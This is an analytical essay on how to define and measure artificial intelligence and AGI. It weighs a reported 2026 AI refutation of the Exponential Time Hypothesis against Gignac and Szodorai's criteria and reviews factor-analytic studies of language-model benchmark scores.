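An open research problem has no known answer to leak. In October 2026, Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which the computer scientists Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999.

The hypothesis concerns a type of logic puzzle called 3-SAT. Each puzzle has n variables, which can be true or false, and a list of conditions with up to three variables each, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to find out whether any assignment of values meets all the conditions. Trying every assignment takes about 2ⁿ steps, so each extra variable doubles the work. Researchers had found faster methods, but the time still grew exponentially. The hypothesis, as stated by Cook (2026) in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, is that exponential growth is unavoidable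 in the worst case. More exactly, there is some constant c above zero such that no algorithm can solve the hardest cases in fewer than about 2^(cn) steps. In Anthropic's algorithm the exponent grows more slowly than n, so for large enough n it takes fewer than 2^(cn) steps, however small c is. The algorithm also counts the assignments that work, which is a harder problem.

How does this result fare against each clause of Gignac and Szodorai's operational definition of artificial intelligence?

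Every program meets the clause about algorithms, so it matters more who did the work. Anthropic credits the core algorithm to an internal Claude model working without human intervention. This avoids Gignac and Szodorai's complaint about the Tower of Hanoi program, that its programmers had dictated the strategy.

The case also fits the clause about maximal capacity, because a single success shows that a system can do at least this much, even if it usually fails. It is a bad guide to typical performance, because nobody outside the companies knows how many other open problems their models tried and failed to solve.

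The case is strongest on novelty. No training set contained the answer, because no one had found it. Hundreds of papers had assumed the hypothesis, so a model that repeated what the field believed would have got the answer wrong. But the subject was surely not new to the model. Its training would have included a great deal about 3-SAT and about algorithms in general, and Anthropic's paper lists 92 references. Whether that training counts as practice on similar problems depends on what "similar" means.

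The task was not standardized. OpenAI announced its own refutation on the same day, so at least two systems solved the problem, but each company chose its own model, instructions and computing budget. Gignac and Szodorai criticize this practice even in ordinary benchmarks. Without standard conditions, no one can tell which model is more capable or how either compares with a person. But this gives no reason to doubt that the problem was new or that the models solved it.

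Veridical scoring works better here than in the psychologists' own vocabulary example, because Lean, a program for checking proofs, verifies every step, whereas the right definition of "ambiguous" rests on agreement among language experts. Someone still has to confirm that the statement in Lean means the same as the printed theorem. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) quotes Anthropic's paper as saying that AI models made this comparison. People can make it too. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider read OpenAI's Lean statement and found it correct for a somewhat weaker bound than the printed one, though still strong enough to refute the hypothesis.

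Szeider also calculated that OpenAI's algorithm does nothing more than an exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store a larger input, so the algorithm has no practical use. But the task was to settle a theoretical question, and the models did. Gignac and Szodorai suggest scientific advances as one outcome that could show whether measures of artificial intelligence are valid.

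### Expertise and the distance from training

In March 2026 the computer scientist Donald Knuth announced, in a note quoted by Willison (2026), that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved a problem he had been working on for several weeks. One could still call this artificial expertise, because the model had extensive training and performed exceptionally well, but the same is true of every mathematician who solves an open problem. If Knuth had solved it first, his solution would have shown intelligence as well as the expertise he gained from decades of practice.

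The paper's best example of expertise without general improvement is S.F., whose technique for memorising digits did not help him with letters. His case differs from that of a model that refutes what its field believed. So "expertise" can still describe the model's result, but it is no longer an alternative to intelligence.

A better defence of the label is that mathematics may be unusually easy to train for, because a computer can check the answers, and success there may not carry over to fields where answers can't be checked. This seems right, but it is an objection about breadth, since a system could solve new problems in mathematics and still be useless in other fields.

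Pfister and Jud's objection also applies here, since they count mathematics among the areas where massive trialling works. Anthropic has described how much trialling Claude did on an earlier project. In August 2026 an employee who is not a mathematician asked it to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Claude tried 650 ideas and none worked. In a second attempt, it spent a day and a half directing about 60 subagents, which ran thousands of numerical checks. It did not prove the hypothesis, but it found a new lower bound related to it.

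This is a lot of trial and error, and the checks made it possible. But every formal proof is a combination of permitted steps that a computer can check. In principle, a program could find a proof of any provable theorem by listing all possible proofs in order of length, though for a hard theorem it would never finish in practice. If combining known steps and checking the result ruled out intelligence, no mathematics would count as intelligent work. A good solver needs far fewer candidates than the listing program, and 650 is very few. Richardson and colleagues could even count the failed ideas in Claude's favour, as trial and revision, though a person chose the problem.

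How new a problem is depends on how close the training examples are to it. The 960-line program was clearly not solving a new problem, because its programmers had already written down the method and only the numbers changed. The ARC-AGI puzzles are further from the training examples, since a system may know the format and the basic operations but not the rule. With the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the model had background knowledge and tools, but no one had the answer.

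Gignac and Szodorai rule out practice with "similar problems" but do not say where in this range the ban should stop. Ruling out only practice that supplies the answer, or a method that just needs to be carried out, is more sensible than ruling out all related practice, which would absurdly imply that no trained mathematician has ever used intelligence to prove a theorem. S.F.'s digit recall still fails this test, as do the Raven solvers that could manage only familiar relations. The refutation passes unless its key idea was already published, which specialists can check. For a private puzzle, usually only the AI system's developer can search the training data for similar problems.

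## Artificial general intelligence as a pattern across systems

People distinguish artificial general intelligence (AGI) from skill in one field, such as mathematics. Most of them use the term for a level of ability, which a machine reaches once it is about as capable as a person at most mental tasks.

Gignac and Szodorai think this is the wrong meaning of "general". They define AGI as "a theoretical construct representing the shared variance in AI systems' performance". By this definition, there is AGI if systems that do well on one kind of test tend to do well on the others. The tests have to be diverse and cover more than one modality, such as verbal and spatial tasks. AGI in this sense is a property of a population of systems, as *g* is a property of a population of people.

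Gignac and Szodorai base their case against the usual definition on what psychologists know about *g*. It appears among people of low ability as well as high, and researchers have reported general factors in dogs, deer and orangutans. So "general" does not mean "human-level" in psychology, and Gignac and Szodorai expect AGI to appear across nearly the whole range of AI performance. They also reject definitions that list capabilities, such as perceiving, learning and acting autonomously in many environments. They say these definitions describe intelligence, so the word "general" adds nothing.

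This shows that two fields use "general" to mean different things, but not that computer scientists misuse it, since the word also has the ordinary meaning "broad". The two definitions also concern different questions, as some arithmetic shows.

### A worked example

Suppose that k tests all correlate with one another at r. Rescale the scores so that each test has a variance of 1, which makes the total variance k. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of this total as possible. Here every test gets the same weight, and the component's variance is 1 + (k − 1)r: 1 for a test's own variance, plus r for each of the other tests. Its share of the total is therefore

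(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

If ten tests all correlate with one another at 0.5, the first principal component accounts for (1 + 4.5) / 10, or 55%, of the total variance. At a correlation of 0.8, it accounts for 82%. Factor analysis excludes the variance specific to each test, so it gives a lower share, which in this simple case equals the correlation.

The formula does not depend on how high the scores are. If three systems score 2, 4 and 6 out of 100 on every test, every correlation between tests is 1 and the component accounts for all the variance. Adding 90 points to every score changes neither result, so the low-scoring systems provide as much evidence of AGI, in the 2024 sense, as systems that score 92, 94 and 96.

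One system tested once provides no evidence of artificial general intelligence, because there are no differences between systems to correlate. For people, Gignac and Szodorai describe a possible alternative, which is to test the same person many times. Schmiedek and colleagues gave 101 people nine tests on 100 occasions and found that a person's working memory and episodic memory tended to rise and fall together. But a language model has no tired or distracted days, so this approach would probably reveal much less about a machine.

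The factor also disappears if every system scores 100 on every test, because the scores again don't vary. Testers could write harder tests, as they would for people. But under this definition, universal success removes the evidence for AGI, so researchers can't use it to judge whether a machine has caught up with humans.

### Scoring a single system

The best version of the level-based view uses the same model of human abilities as Gignac and Szodorai, the CHC model. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They derive ten abilities from the CHC model, adapt human tests for each, and make each worth 10% of the total score. A score of 100% means AGI. Their co-author Kevin McGrew also co-wrote the account of the model that Gignac and Szodorai rely on.

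| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

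This approach avoids the problems in the worked example. It can score a single system, it gives weak systems low marks, and it counts universal success as success. It also answers the complaint that capability-based definitions can't tell AGI from AI, because a program that excels at only one ability gets at most 10%. It doesn't need *g*, and Gignac and Szodorai note that some CHC theorists are happy for researchers to ignore *g* and use only the broad abilities.

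Its weak point is the weighting. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that although CHC theory arose independently of AI, the choice of how to adapt and weight the tests did not. GPT-5 got 29 of the 30 available points for knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, but only 28 of the other 70. If those three abilities made up half of the total, its score would rise from 57% to about 68% without any change in the model. The weights don't affect a score of 100%, which requires full marks on every ability, so the threshold for AGI is less arbitrary than the scores below it.

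In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) object to measuring intelligence on any single scale. They define general intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. They argue that there is no correct list of goals and environments and no correct way to weight them, so for any formula that scores a system, an equally plausible formula gives a very different score. They call AI "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make. On their view, a bizarre mistake doesn't disprove a machine's general intelligence, just as optical illusions don't disprove ours. A high IQ score doesn't establish it either, because puzzle-solving goes with other abilities only in humans, if at all.

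This is a strong objection to treating 57% as a measurement of GPT-5's progress. It is weaker against Gignac and Szodorai, because factor analysis derives its weights from the correlations between test scores, although researchers still choose the tests. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's case also depends partly on abilities being only weakly related. They cite the psychologist Howard Gardner for this claim about humans, but it is hard to reconcile with the positive manifold in people's test scores. Researchers can check whether the claim holds for machines.

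### Studies of AI scores

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks. Scores on different tasks had an average correlation of 0.56. Three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of text), accounted for 82% of the variance. They concluded that the models' capabilities "are not monolithic". Gignac and Szodorai, however, think the same study suggests a general factor, because the three factors correlate at 0.39 on average.

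Both could be right, since human abilities also form separate groups and still yield *g*. But the evidence is weak. Cohere and OpenAI made 17 of the 29 models, many of them different sizes or versions of one design, and the three-factor model fitted poorly. A single capacity behind all the scores would not explain why models with extra training in following instructions tended to score higher on reasoning and lower on language modelling.

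In *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models*, Ilić (2023) analyzed all 1,232 models on a public leaderboard. The average correlation among 22 subtests was 0.84, and one factor accounted for 85% of the variance. Ilić also repeatedly drew two separate sets of ten subtests at random, and the factor scores from the two sets correlated at 0.99.

That result is less impressive than it sounds because nearly all the subtests came from a single collection of multiple-choice exams, MMLU. Ilić also dropped the subtests on which too many models were close to guessing. This was sensible because guesses are mostly noise, but it means the 85% applies only to subtests that most models could partly do. Ilić did not filter out related models either. A leaderboard can contain many slightly modified copies of the same model, and each counts as a separate case but adds little information.

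In 2024, Ilić and Gignac cut a set of 3,862 models to 591 to remove near-copies, first using a clustering program and then comparing names and sizes. Looser filters that kept 1,599 or 2,415 models gave very similar results. Near-copies are therefore probably not the main reason for the correlations, though two models with different names can still descend from the same original.

Their 12 tests were meant to represent four CHC abilities: fluid reasoning, domain-specific knowledge, reading and writing, and quantitative knowledge. The average correlation was 0.73, and the general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, well above the human figure. But the structure they had predicted, with a general factor above four separate abilities, failed because it produced impossible negative values for two variances. They got an acceptable fit with a general factor plus one combined factor for knowledge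 and reading, after allowing for extra links between three pairs of similar tests. Since they settled on this model after seeing the data, it needs to be confirmed on new data.

So the study supports a general factor better than it supports the CHC model as a description of machine abilities. A Japanese study supports the same conclusion. Han, Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *LLMの知能は人間と同様の構造を持つか* ("Does the intelligence of LLMs have the same structure as that of humans?"), tested 88 open models on 54 tasks. A model based on CHC abilities reached only 0.46 on a common index of fit, where 1 is perfect and 0.95 is the usual minimum. Even a model they derived from the scores themselves reached only 0.76.

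Part of the problem was that every language model failed many of the same subtasks, which therefore gave little information about how the models differed. When Han and colleagues averaged the subtasks within the two largest collections, the fit of the data-derived model rose to 0.98, with three factors that resemble specialist knowledge, reasoning and common sense. They treat this result as provisional because another index still showed a poor fit and 88 is a small sample. They did not estimate how much a single general factor would explain.

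### Has the factor weakened?

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tracked the general factor over time using four benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming. Among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, the average correlation was 0.90 and the first component accounted for 92% of the variance, about the share expected from four benchmarks with that average correlation, (1 + 3 × 0.90) / 4. The share fell to 80% among seven models from the next six months and 64% among four later ones. Krakauer attributes the decline to developers no longer all relying on making models bigger and beginning to specialise, for example in long chains of reasoning.

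Four models are too few to establish anything about four tests, and Krakauer says he cannot confirm the apparent second factor. He puts more weight on a comparison with five benchmarks, in which the share fell from 92% to 77%, but it includes only seven models in each period. The models' average score also rose from 59% to 80% between those periods. As scores approach the ceiling, the differences between models shrink and correlations can fall, even if none of the models has specialised.

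Larger datasets from 2026 still show a strong general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports one that accounts for 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) puts the figure at almost 70%, with up to two further factors. *AGC-Bench* (2026), which covers only creativity, finds a single factor that explains 81.5% of the variance among 83 models, and still 76.8% after correcting for fluid reasoning. These studies don't follow the factor over time, so they can't rule out a decline among the newest models, but they are evidence against a collapse.

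Krakauer also misreports Ilić and Gignac. He writes that they settled on achievement rather than intelligence, and that their abbreviation AGA stands for "artificial general achievement". In their paper it stands for "artificial general ability", a name they chose to leave open whether the factor is achievement or intelligence. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the correct name. Krakauer's mistake is understandable, because Gignac and Szodorai had suggested "artificial general achievement" for the same kind of factor a few months earlier.

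### Why the scores correlate

The factor may simply reflect newer models being better at everything. Krakauer tested this by removing the effect of release date from the scores of 19 models. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, so the trend explains some of the pattern, but far from all.

Shared training data is harder to rule out. Krakauer notes that language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, which could make their scores correlate without any common mechanism. In a school where some pupils attend every lesson and others skip most of them, marks in history, chemistry and French would correlate even if the pupils were equally bright. Similarly, a model that has learned from more and better text would do better on most exams. One would therefore expect a general factor whether the scores reflect intelligence or achievement, and its size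 can't be used to tell which.

Experiments might show why AI systems' scores on different tests correlate. Gignac and Szodorai suggest varying the systems' speed and efficiency to see how the correlations change, which no one could do with people. Researchers could also vary the training data. If models trained on equally broad text still differed consistently across all tests, the school explanation, that some models do better across tests because they were trained more broadly, would look much weaker.

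Another problem is that Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests were similar to one another, which they acknowledge may have inflated the factor. None of the tests measured spatial ability, short-term memory or processing speed. Ilić and Gignac avoided the name AGI partly because the 2024 definition requires both verbal and spatial tasks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* likewise treats its strong factor as a sign that many popular benchmarks measure the same thing.

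Gignac and Szodorai are especially interested in memory span, because success at it would be hard to dismiss as achievement. They compare it to a model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. In March 2024, context windows ranged from 2,048 tokens (pieces of words) for GPT-3 to 200,000 for Claude 2.1. But developers set the window when they design a model, so it is more like the size of a computer's memory than a test result. A better measure would be how much of a long text the model can recall accurately.

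Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-4 at 4% in mathematics and GPT-5 at 10%, but gave both models the same scores for memory storage and speed. Two models can't establish a correlation, but if this pattern is common, a broader set of tests would yield a weaker general factor, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel would expect.

### AI metrics and real-world outcomes

Gignac and Szodorai want a discipline of "AI metrics", a counterpart to psychometrics for machines, with standardized, reliable and valid tests. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks instead of a fixed test, and let anyone assess a system by hand with the best evaluations available. This makes it harder for developers to train for the test, but two testers could give the same model different scores.

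The psychometric approach has produced much shorter tests. In *Psychometrically derived 60-question benchmarks*, Gignac and Ilić (2025) used the results of 591 models to cut HellaSwag, Winogrande and GSM8K to about 60 questions each. The full benchmarks have between 1,267 and 10,042 questions in the 2024 study. The short versions had reliabilities of 0.96 to 0.99 and correlated at about 0.90 with the full ones. Random error alone would leave the correlation between such reliable tests higher than 0.90, so the short versions probably measure something slightly different.

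A person can take a 60-question test, which makes direct comparisons with machines practical. Parallel versions of a short test are also easier to write, and testers could keep some private to reduce contamination. But equal scores might reflect different abilities in a person and a machine.

Gignac and Szodorai value *g* less for the correlations between tests than for what it predicts outside them, including school results, occupation, income and length of life. They want AI measures to meet the same standard by predicting outcomes such as scientific advances, productivity and quality of life. They admit that suitable outcomes are hard to find, because people use AI for different things. A model's economic effect also depends on its price and how many people use it.

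None of the factor studies has met this demand. Ilić found a correlation of 0.48 between the general factor and a model's size, and Ilić and Gignac found 0.54, but size is a possible cause of ability, not an outcome of it. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score does not directly predict automation. A fair test would check whether the factor scores of a large group of models predict success at real work better than size or release date does.
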